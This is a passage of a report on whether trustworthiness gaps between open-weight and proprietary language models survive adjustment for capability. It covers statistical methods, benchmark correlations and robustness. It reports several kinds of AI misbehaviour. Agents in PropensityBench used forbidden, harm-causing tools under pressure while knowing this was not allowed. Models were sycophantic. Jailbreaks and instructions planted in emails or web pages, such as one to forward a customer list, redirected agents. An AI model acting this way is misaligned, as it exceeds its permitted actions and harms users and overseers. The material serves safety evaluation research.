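Very weak models can also distort the line. CroissantLLM, a French open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Global-MMLU. Jailbreaks succeeded against it only 8 percent of the time, but 63 percent of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Including models like this could make safety appear to fall as capability rises, when the weak models just didn't follow the request. Leaving out models far below the overlap avoids this.

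### Partial rank correlation

The third adjustment uses ranks instead of raw scores, which reduces the influence of extreme scores and doesn't assume that the raw scores are linearly related. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used it to check whether two safety tests still agree once capability is held constant. They ranked the models on both tests and on capability, giving tied models the average of their ranks. They then used regression to predict each test's ranks from the capability ranks, and correlated the two sets of residuals (actual minus predicted ranks).

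A researcher can study the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by replacing one of the tests with the proprietary label, again coded as 1 or 0. In the worked example, dimension 1 ranks the models exactly as capability does, so all its residuals are zero and its partial correlation with the label cannot be computed. Dimension 2 ranks the models exactly as the label does, so its residuals are identical to the label's and the partial correlation is 1.

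This method shows how consistently proprietary models rank higher at a given capability, but not how large the gap is. A gap of 1 point or 16 points on dimension 2 would produce the same partial correlation of 1.

Correlations from small groups of models are also unreliable, with or without an adjustment. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

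### Mixed-effects models

Models from one developer tend to resemble each other because they share training data, methods and safety policies. Ten models from two companies therefore provide much less evidence than ten from ten companies. A mixed-effects model allows for this by adding a term to the regression:

score = a + b × capability + g × proprietary + developer effect + error

The developer effect is how far one developer's models, as a group, tend to score above or below what the rest of the equation predicts. Researchers treat these effects as random draws centred on zero and estimate how much they vary. They can group models by family, such as Llama or Qwen, in the same way.

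The grouping of models by developer mainly affects how certain the adjusted gap is. Suppose the open-weight and proprietary groups each have 15 models, five from each of three developers. The developers' averages vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and models from the same developer vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5. Treating all the models as independent gives the gap a standard error, or typical error from chance, of 4.1 points. Accounting for the developers raises it to √(2 × (10²/3 + 5²/15)) ≈ 8.4 points. A 10-point gap would look well established with the smaller standard error but quite doubtful with the larger one.

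The gap in the main comparison in *XL-SafetyBench* depends heavily on a few developers. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 70 percent of the time against three leading open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and 34 percent of the time against seven proprietary ones. Both of Anthropic's models were below 6 percent. Excluding them raises the proprietary average to 46 percent and shrinks the raw gap from 35 points to 24. The open-weight models varied even more, from 18 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to 99 percent for Mistral Large 3.

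Wang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by repeatedly resampling whole developers instead of single models. After adjusting for knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks and a separate jailbreak test, with a 95 percent range of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled developers. Developers in their data also appear to differ in ways that capability doesn't capture. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero, and models from different developers often differed in safety despite similar knowledge scores.

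Comparing open-weight and proprietary models from the same developer is especially useful because it holds many company-wide differences constant. For example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released the proprietary GPT-5.

### A correlation that disappears within models

Choi and colleagues also used their ten leading models to check whether general ability explains resistance to jailbreaks. They measured each model's Global-MMLU accuracy and attack success in ten languages, which gave 100 pairs of scores. The two measures had a correlation of −0.47, so higher accuracy tended to go with fewer successful attacks.

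They then removed the average differences between models and between languages. For each score, this means calculating

remainder = score − model's mean − language's mean + overall mean

The remainder is positive when a model does better in a language than expected from the model's average and the language's average. Among the remainders, the correlation between accuracy and attack success was −0.03. The correlation between accuracy and awareness of local taboos, which the benchmark also tests, fell from 0.84 to 0.23.

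So a model wasn't noticeably easier to jailbreak in the languages where it did unusually badly on general questions. The original correlation came almost entirely from average differences between models and between languages. This doesn't rule out that more capable models are safer in every language, because subtracting each model's mean would remove that effect too. The subtraction would also remove any gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because each model belongs to the same group in all ten languages.

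Noise may explain part of the drop. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4 percent in Korean to 89.2 percent in English, and individual scores have a margin of error of about 3 points. Once the averages are removed, much of the remaining variation could be chance, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

### What a noisy capability score does

Capability scores contain errors, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions and some answer keys are wrong. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences. Suppose that, in the worked example, reliability is 0.7 and the errors average zero within each group.

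The open-weight model with a measured capability of 50 is 10 points above its group's average of 40, and the proprietary model at 50 is 10 points below its group's average of 60. On average, 30 percent of such a difference is luck, so the best estimates of their real capability are 47 and 53. The two models look equally capable but probably differ by 6 points, which produces a false gap of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points on dimension 1.

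Regression has the same problem. The noise flattens the slope from 0.8 to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the adjusted gap becomes 16 − 0.56 × 20 = 4.8 instead of 0. The general formula is

false gap = (1 − reliability) × true slope × difference in average capability

which here is 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8. Dimension 2 has a slope of zero, so its gap stays at 16. On any dimension that improves with capability, this error makes the more capable group look more trustworthy than it is.

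The reliability in the formula must be the reliability within each group, which is usually lower than the reliability across all the models. In this example, the same amount of noise gives a reliability of about 0.85 across all six models, because they cover a wider range of capability than either group alone.

Testing more models doesn't remove the bias that remains after controlling for an imprecise measure of capability. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, reduced the correlation only to 0.33.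 When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, 92 percent of the runs showed a false link. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias, so a false link becomes more likely to pass a test of statistical significance.

If we know the reliability, we can divide the fitted slope by it. In the example, this gives 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8, and the false gap disappears. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error in the analysis from the start. The published ranges for the Epoch index give some idea of how large its errors are.

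Some errors in measuring capability may favour one group. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. A score based on public benchmarks may therefore overstate their capability. If it does so by 5 points, an open-weight model with a measured capability of 50 has a true capability of 45. It scores 56 on dimension 1, while a proprietary model at 50 scores 60, so the measurement error alone creates a gap of 4 points.

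### Why size is a poor substitute

Matching on parameter counts instead works badly, although they are exact and easy to find for open-weight models. Four open-weight models show why. Their scores are from the Epoch index as of October 2025, and the first and third models come from the same company.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (calculations) | Index score |
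|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 122.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 135.5 |

Matching by total parameters pairs Llama 4 Maverick with Llama 3.1 405B, which is nine months older and 5 points less capable. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so one could match it by active parameters instead. The closest of the older models is then Gemma 2 27B, which is more than 10 points less capable. Matching by training compute gives the same poor pair, because Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 2 27B took almost the same amount.

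Newer models do better at a given size partly because developers train them on far more text per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

Size can also be a poor guide to capability among models of the same generation. On the Japanese version of the Global-MMLU questions, LLM-JP-4, with 32 billion parameters, got 77.6 percent right, while Stockmark-2, with 100 billion, got 58.8 percent.

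### Three different questions

A buyer who wants to know which available model is safer needs the raw scores of individual models, because the raw gap between open-weight and proprietary models only compares group averages. In *XL-SafetyBench*, for example, the open-weight Qwen3.5 resisted more jailbreaks than five of the seven proprietary models.

The adjusted gap compares equally capable models, so it can leave out some of the benefit of a developer's care. Suppose two developers start with identical models that score 40 for capability and 52 for truthfulness. The proprietary developer adds a long stage of post-training that teaches the model to check its answers, which raises capability to 50 and truthfulness to 60. The open-weight developer trains a larger model, which also reaches 50 and 60 because it has learned more. The adjusted gap is zero, although the extra post-training improved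 truthfulness by 8 points.

Adjusting for capability misleads when the researcher wants to assess post-training, because higher capability is one of its results. Adjusting for capability before post-training would avoid this, but developers of proprietary models rarely offer those earlier versions. A similar problem arises when the capability and trustworthiness scores measure nearly the same thing. If both are based largely on factual questions, holding capability constant removes most of the difference in truthfulness that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

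Refusals can lower a model's capability score and estimates of its size. The adjustment then compares the model with weaker ones, which makes it look better on any dimension that rises with capability.

Neither gap measures the effect of publishing the weights. Publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't change the model's answers, but it let other people retrain the model or run it without Moonshot AI's deployment safeguards. A developer that plans to publish may also train a model differently from the start. Measuring the effect of removing the safeguards would require running the same weights with and without them. To measure the effect on training, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar developers that differed in whether they planned to publish, and matching finished models by capability doesn't provide that comparison.

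## Which trustworthiness scores mainly measure general capability?

Adjusting for capability matters only on tests whose scores rise or fall with it. In 2024, Ren and colleagues identified these tests among a large set of safety benchmarks. Later studies have confirmed some of their results and complicated others.

### The correlations

Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models (models trained to follow instructions in conversation) on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and MedQA (medical exams). They used the first principal component of the results as the capability score. They then ran the same models on each safety test, reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the test's capability correlation. They also correlated scores on each test with training compute for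 the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.82. A safety test whose correlation with capability falls in that range ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. That cut-off is a judgement, but it suits a sample of 26 models, where two unrelated tests would correlate more strongly than 0.39, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty.

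| Test | What earns a high score | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging correctly whether everyday conduct is right or wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picking the true answer over a common misconception | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering a question about two people when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making the same decision about a loan or a scholarship whatever the person's race, gender or age | 0.33 |
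| CrowS-Pairs | Not finding the stereotyped version of a sentence more probable | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Saying that the text doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing a text adventure without harming others or grabbing power | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user seems to prefer | −0.67 |

Training compute gave almost the same figures for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and sycophancy. A developer can expect better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA just from training a larger model for longer, but doing so tends to worsen the sycophancy score.

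Ren and colleagues group the negative correlations with the low ones because they were looking for "safetywashing", their word for presenting a more capable model as a safer one, and a test on which more capable models do worse can't be used for that. But in a comparison of open-weight and proprietary models, a correlation with capability of −0.67 distorts the gap as much as one of 0.67 would. The negative correlation gives the developers of the more capable group too little credit for their training.

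Differences in capability distort some trustworthiness gaps only slightly. MACHIAVELLI scores had a correlation of −0.50 with capability, but they hardly varied between models, so adjusting for capability would change a gap very little.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ren and colleagues suggest that ethics benchmarks differ in whether they test knowledge or propensity. A model does well on ETHICS if it can recognise what most people would call wrong, and this knowledge grows with capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record how a model tends to behave when it has a competing goal, such as winning the game or pleasing the user, and this behaviour doesn't necessarily improve with capability.

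They offer this only as a possible distinction and warn that such intuitions "should never be relied upon or taken seriously" without measurement. Their own figures support the warning. Sycophancy is a propensity, yet it has one of the strongest correlations with capability in the table. WMDP tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but its correlations with capability range from −0.81 to −0.88 because a safe model is supposed to get the answers wrong. Even within ETHICS, the correlation was 0.75 for questions about utilitarian judgements and only 0.39 for questions about duties.

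*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides the sharpest contrast between knowledge and propensity. It tested 12 models as agents, which complete tasks by using software tools. In each of 979 scenarios, the model had a job to finish and two tools presented as able to finish it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to 12 messages put the model under growing pressure, such as from a deadline or a loss of funding. The score is the share of runs in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point.

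Under pressure, the 12 models used a forbidden tool in 47 percent of runs on average, ranging from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly whether they were allowed to use it, they answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time. All 12 would therefore have scored nearly full marks on a test of whether they know the rules.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Pearson correlation was about 0.10, and they conclude that capability is largely separate from this kind of safety. The paper's text and chart caption differ on whether higher-rated models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, but the correlation is close to zero either way.

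This is weak evidence, however, because with 12 models the true correlation could easily be 0.5 in either direction. Arena ratings are also a rough measure of capability, and errors in measuring capability pull a correlation towards zero. Ren and colleagues classed an earlier version of the ratings as an alignment test and found that they had a correlation of 0.62 with the capability score.

By the published scores, the eight proprietary models used the forbidden tool in 43 percent of runs on average, compared with 55 percent for the four open-weight models, a raw gap of 12 points. The differences between developers were much larger, with OpenAI's four models averaging 26 percent and Google's three averaging 75 percent. The open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B, at 23 percent, did better than five of the eight proprietary models.

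Some of the raw gap also apparently came from proprietary models avoiding tools with alarming names. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it, the gap fell to about 6 points, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 16 to 59 percent.

### Do the results carry over to proprietary models?

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, all open-weight, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. They left out proprietary ones mainly because many of the tests require the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, which are hard to obtain for proprietary models.

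Comparing only open-weight models avoids one source of false correlation. If proprietary models are more capable and also have better safety training, safety scores in a mixed group would rise with capability even if capability had no effect on safety. Differences between developers can still create a false correlation among open-weight models.

Applying these results to proprietary models requires extrapolation. Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for only one proprietary model, GPT-4o, and it scored clearly above all the open-weight models. They therefore measured none of the correlations in the capability range of the strongest proprietary models of the time.

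Post-training could also change how these scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have had no post-training. The strong correlations were similar among base and chat models: 0.70 and 0.82 for ETHICS, 0.70 and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, and −0.66 and −0.67 for sycophancy. Two of the weak correlations changed sign between base and chat models, from 0.31 to −0.37 for ambiguous BBQ and from −0.32 to 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs. Chance may account for some of that change, since none of the four figures is large. But if ordinary post-training can reverse a weak correlation, a proprietary developer's heavier post-training might too.

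In a more recent study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 43 open-weight and 10 proprietary models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the better models all scored about the same and four because the scores depended on how models formatted their answers.

For benchmarks with right and wrong answers, they also examined individual questions. They predicted each model's answers on a pair of benchmarks twice, first assuming that both measured one ability and then that they measured two. If the benchmarks measure different things, the second prediction should be better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average improvement was 0.012, both when they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark and when they paired two capability benchmarks. The ethics questions were therefore about as hard to distinguish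 from capability questions as capability questions from different benchmarks were from one another.

This result agrees with the high correlation for ETHICS and comes from newer models. Desai and colleagues found similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. However, only 10 of the 53 models were proprietary, so the pattern could be different among proprietary models without affecting the overall result much.

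Refusals could make the relation between capability and score differ between groups of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions in the study, and Desai and colleagues marked refusals as wrong answers. Its low score therefore mostly reflects a propensity to refuse, whereas a low score from a model that always answers reflects limited knowledge of weapons. A slope estimated from models that always answer would give the wrong correction for models that often refuse.

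### Fairness tests that measure something else

Half of BBQ's questions are disambiguated, and these are close to a reading test. BBQ includes them for comparison with the ambiguous half. Developers nevertheless report accuracy across both halves as a measure of bias, and Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning benchmark than like the other bias benchmarks. Ignoring signs, its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks, with a 95 percent range of 0.07 to 0.23.

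In one of its ambiguous questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and picks a name. Scores on the ambiguous half had no clear link with capability among the older chat models that Ren and colleagues tested. They may have one now, because the disambiguated questions on gender and race have become too easy to show differences between the better models, so those differences have to come from the ambiguous questions.

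The fairness test from *DecodingTrust* has the opposite problem. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and loses marks when its predictions favour one group. Desai and colleagues found that this test resembles knowledge benchmarks more than bias benchmarks, but its correlation with the knowledge benchmarks is negative. They suggest that models with more knowledge of real inequality make more unequal predictions. If a benchmark averaged this test with BBQ accuracy, greater capability would raise the BBQ half of the fairness score and lower the other half.

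Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Among tests of bias, refusal and detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model's gender bias on one benchmark was a better predictor of its racial bias on the same benchmark than of its gender bias on another. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like fairness may have several unrelated parts, so low agreement doesn't prove that any of the tests is bad. But a correlation between capability and one fairness test doesn't show that capability correlates with fairness as a whole.

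### The effect of the answer format

Trustworthiness and capability tests may agree partly because their questions share a format. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, short answers with an exact solution, and free responses graded by a language model. They used regression to see what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Sharing a format raised the correlation by about 0.28, and sharing a concept raised it by about 0.14. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, sharing a format raised the correlation by 0.53 and the effect of sharing a concept disappeared.

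All 12 of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks have fixed answers, so a multiple-choice test of truthfulness has a head start in correlating with them. TruthfulQA allows a check because it has several versions:

| Version of TruthfulQA | Capability correlation among chat models |
|---|---|
| The model picks from a list of answers | 0.81 |
| The model writes an answer, which must be true | 0.33 |
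| The model writes an answer, which must be true and informative | 0.73 |

Most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.33 disappears when the answer also has to be informative, so format does not explain most of it. A model that replies "I have no comment" has said nothing false, so it passes in the second version but fails in the third. Committing to a correct answer depends heavily on capability, much more than avoiding false statements does, because a weak model can avoid them by staying vague.

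The gap between open-weight and proprietary models can depend on how a benchmark scores evasive answers. A benchmark that gives them full marks favors cautious models, regardless of how much they know, while one that requires informative answers favors the more capable group.

### Refusal and truthfulness are separate

If general capability drove all trustworthiness scores, a single underlying quality would explain most of the differences between models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such a quality in eight safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 open-weight and proprietary models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the kind of formula Epoch AI uses for its capability index. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a small number of underlying qualities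 that would explain the correlations between benchmarks.

One factor explained 47 percent of the variation, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The case for a third factor is less secure than the case for a second, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. They describe the three as follows:

- **Refusal strictness:** Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also did so on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. The same models did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that merely look harmful.
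- **Truthfulness:** This factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer. The second is a set of harmful requests, so its name and purpose would have put it with the refusal tests.
- **Contextual harm:** This factor combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of just 0.01. The study has no capability score, so it can't show directly which of them follows capability. But two unrelated qualities can't both follow it closely, because the squares of their correlations with capability can't add up to more than 1:

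(truthfulness correlation)² + (refusal correlation)² ≤ 1

If truthfulness had a correlation of 0.8 with capability among these models, refusal strictness could have a correlation with capability of at most 0.6 in either direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Adjusting for capability could then remove most of a gap in truthfulness but leave much of a gap in refusals.

### How the choice of tests sets the overall gap

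The raw gap in an overall trustworthiness score depends on how many of its tests have scores that rise with capability, fall with it, or do neither. In the invented example below, the proprietary models are 20 points more capable on average, so the adjusted gap is the raw gap minus 20 times the slope of the score against capability.

| Dimension | Open-weight | Proprietary | Raw gap | Slope | Adjusted gap |
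|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 55 | 71 | 16 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ethical knowledge | 60 | 74 | 14 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 70 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 66 | 60 | −6 | −0.5 | 4 |

Suppose that two benchmarks use these same scores. Benchmark A gives 40 percent of the weight each to truthfulness and ethical knowledge, and 10 percent each to refusals and sycophancy. Benchmark B reverses these weights.

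| | Open-weight overall | Proprietary overall | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 59.6 | 71.4 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Benchmark B | 65.9 | 68.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The raw gap is more than five times as large on Benchmark A as on Benchmark B, although the models and their scores are the same. After adjustment, the gap is four times as large on Benchmark B. Nearly all of Benchmark A's raw gap comes from capability, so comparing only the raw gaps would wrongly suggest that Benchmark A provides the stronger evidence of careful proprietary training.

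Designers who take a plain average of four truthfulness tests, four tests of ethical knowledge, one refusal test and one sycophancy test give their benchmark the same weights as Benchmark A, even if they didn't choose those weights deliberately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly point out that in safety benchmarks, an unweighted average counts a behaviour several times if several tests measure it. The correlation of 0.69 between capability and the overall score in MultiTrust-X also depends partly on that benchmark's mix of tasks.

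Combining tests that reward opposite behaviour causes a further problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.18 among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with their original scoring. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three tests measured strictness, raised it to 0.78. In a plain average of the original scores, a stricter model gains on two tests and loses on the third. If proprietary models are stricter, adding refusal tests will widen their lead in overall safety and adding over-refusal tests will narrow it, even when the models' behaviour stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting such qualities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

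## Does robustness improve with capability?

Robustness tests cover at least three different qualities. Suppose a company uses a language model to handle its email. One test might check whether the model still interprets a customer's message correctly after typing errors are added. Another might check whether it keeps refusing to help with a fraud when a user persists. A third might check whether it ignores an instruction hidden in an incoming message, such as one to forward the customer list to a stranger.

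The test with typing errors requires a right answer, which a weak model may not be able to give. In the other two tests, a model fails by doing what an attacker wants, and a weak model can pass just because it can't do it. There is therefore no reason to expect all three scores to rise with capability.

### The 2024 correlations

Ren and colleagues ran six robustness tests on their open-weight chat models in 2024. Three score answers on altered or misleading text. In ANLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items chosen because the best models of the time got them wrong. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ use altered versions of items from GLUE, an older set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The other three measure how often a model refuses harmful requests that use jailbreaks.

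| Test | What it scores | Capability correlation | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Right answers on misleading text | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | Right answers on altered text | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Right answers on altered text | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refusals | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| TAP (automated jailbreaks) | Refusals | −0.428 | −0.225 |
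| GCG (automated jailbreaks) | Refusals | −0.284 | −0.092 |

ANLI ranks models much as another capability test would. The three refusal scores correlate negatively with capability, but with 26 models, only one of the correlations (−0.428) is larger than chance would usually produce. Refusal under attack doesn't seem to have improved with capability among these models, but whether it got worse is much less certain.

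### Why altered text behaves like ordinary accuracy

Ren and colleagues also ran the GLUE tasks without the alterations and found a correlation with capability of 0.617, close to the 0.655 for AdvGLUE and somewhat above the 0.458 for AdvGLUE++. The alterations therefore did little to weaken the correlation.

Leaving aside wrong answers that become right by luck, the score has two parts:

accuracy on altered text = accuracy on original text × share of right answers that survive the alteration

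Suppose a strong model gets 90 percent of the original items right and a weak one gets 60 percent, and each keeps 80 percent of its right answers after the alteration. They then score 72 and 48 percent. Both models lost the same proportion of their right answers, but the 24-point gap between their scores could be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided this problem by attacking each model only on items it had already got right. They trained models from two open-weight families, Pythia (7.6 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), on simple classification tasks. They then tested each model with attacks fitted to it. Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack overturned almost all of the smallest Pythia model's right answers and fewer than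 20 percent of the largest one's. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Among the Qwen2.5 models, robustness clearly improved with size on only two of four tasks.

Everyday changes of wording are a milder test, and larger models handle them better up to a point. *FLUKE* (2025) altered school mathematics questions in 11 ways, such as misspelling words or adding a negation, and gave each model an unrobustness score, where lower is better. Averaged over the 11 alterations, Llama 3.1 scored 10.4 percent with 8 billion parameters, 3.8 percent with 70 billion and 5.4 percent with 405 billion. For spelling alone, the scores were 10, 2 and 2 percent. Negation remained hard at every size, with scores of 22, 17 and 18 percent.

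*MathRobust-LV* (2025), which reworded mathematics problems, found a similar levelling off. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had 30 to 60 percent accuracy on the original problems and fell sharply on the reworded ones. Models with about 30 billion started at 85 to 90 percent and lost only 1 to 5 percent, and increasing the size to 70 billion added very little.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and robustness among ten small models, with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. It measured robustness as the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across several wordings of a prompt. The correlation between size and this difference ranged from −0.244 to 0.474 across five benchmarks, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. Ten models in such a narrow size range are too few to rule out a real trend.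 The measure also makes very weak models look robust, because a model that guesses has about the same low accuracy with every wording.

More capable models score higher on altered text mainly because they are more accurate on the original text. Larger models also handle ordinary rewording better, but neither size nor capability reliably protects a model against attacks tailored to it. Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in image models. The correlation between capability and scores was 0.979 on a fixed set of naturally confusing photographs and −0.418 on images altered specifically to fool the model being tested.

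### Refusal and altered text in the same families

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on several sizes of the same model families. The altered-text score combines AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and the refusal score combines three sets of jailbreaks. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Altered text | Refusal under attack |
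|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 27 | 52.2, 55.7, 65.1, 66.1, 69.8 | 54.5, 62.8, 98.6, 98.8, 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 54.2, 62.1, 68.6, 67.3 | 53.5, 49.2, 49.7, 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 53.0, 61.1, 70.1, 75.2 | 45.6, 52.9, 72.7, 73.6 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 36.2, 43.9, 56.9, 67.6 | 67.6, 58.3, 55.4, 47.8 |

Altered-text scores rise with size in all four families, apart from a small dip in the largest Gemma 3 model. Refusal scores rise with size in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but fall slightly in Gemma 3 and by 20 points in Llama 3.

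The Llama result calls for some caution because the four models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) and may differ in safety training as well as size. The smallest may also have been unable to follow some of the jailbreaks, which would make it look safer than it is.

Even so, the developer seems to matter far more than size for refusals. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters scored 98.6, about the same as the proprietary Claude Haiku 4.5 at 98.5. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored only 47.8, close to the proprietary Grok 3 mini at 47.4. The ten proprietary models' scores span 51 points on refusals but only 16 on altered text. Deniz and colleagues conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, a model's safety profile depends on how its developer trained it rather than on its size.

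Size can still make safety training more effective. Howe and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had such training, and found that each larger model held to its refusals more reliably than the next smaller one. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn a safe response, as they also saw in their own experiments training models to resist attacks. If so, more capable models benefit more from safety training, but developers still have to provide it.

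In *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that larger open-weight models could be more vulnerable than smaller ones to prompts containing malicious examples, and that safety fine-tuning reduced the problem.

Deniz and colleagues also report that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 2.6 on altered text, compared with 56.9 for the original model. The tasks offer only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score at least 30. A score of 2.6 therefore suggests that many replies weren't in a form the marking could recognise. Deniz and colleagues instead attribute the drop to a training method that leaves the model brittle.

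### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An agent reads web pages, emails and files while it works, and anyone who can write to those sources can try to give it instructions. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) measured how well 34 models resist such attacks when running an agent. They posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised it to include newer models.

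The b3 benchmark has ten invented agents, including a legal assistant and a cycling coach. Each test gives the model the full context an agent would have at one moment, with the attack already in place. Each agent comes in three versions: one with basic instructions, one with stricter instructions, and one in which the same model also acts as a judge to catch attacks.

The attacks came from a game in which players tried to make the agents misbehave. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the researchers kept the 210 strongest, or 21 for each agent. A model faces each attack five times on each version of the agent, and every reply gets a mark from 0, if the attack achieved nothing, to 1, if it achieved everything the attacker wanted. The vulnerability score is the average mark:

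vulnerability score = (sum of all marks) / (30 agent versions × 21 attacks × 5 repeats)

A lower score is better. The score covers both tests with planted instructions and tests in which the user is the attacker. The best and worst models vary by type of attack.

Letting a model reason before it answers made most models less vulnerable. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became more vulnerable. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning also generally helped open-weight models resist planted instructions. Their refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same, so reasoning may help only with working out whose instructions to follow.

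Size made no clear difference in b3. Without reasoning, larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes did worse. With reasoning, the larger models did modestly better than the smaller ones, mostly because the smallest did badly.

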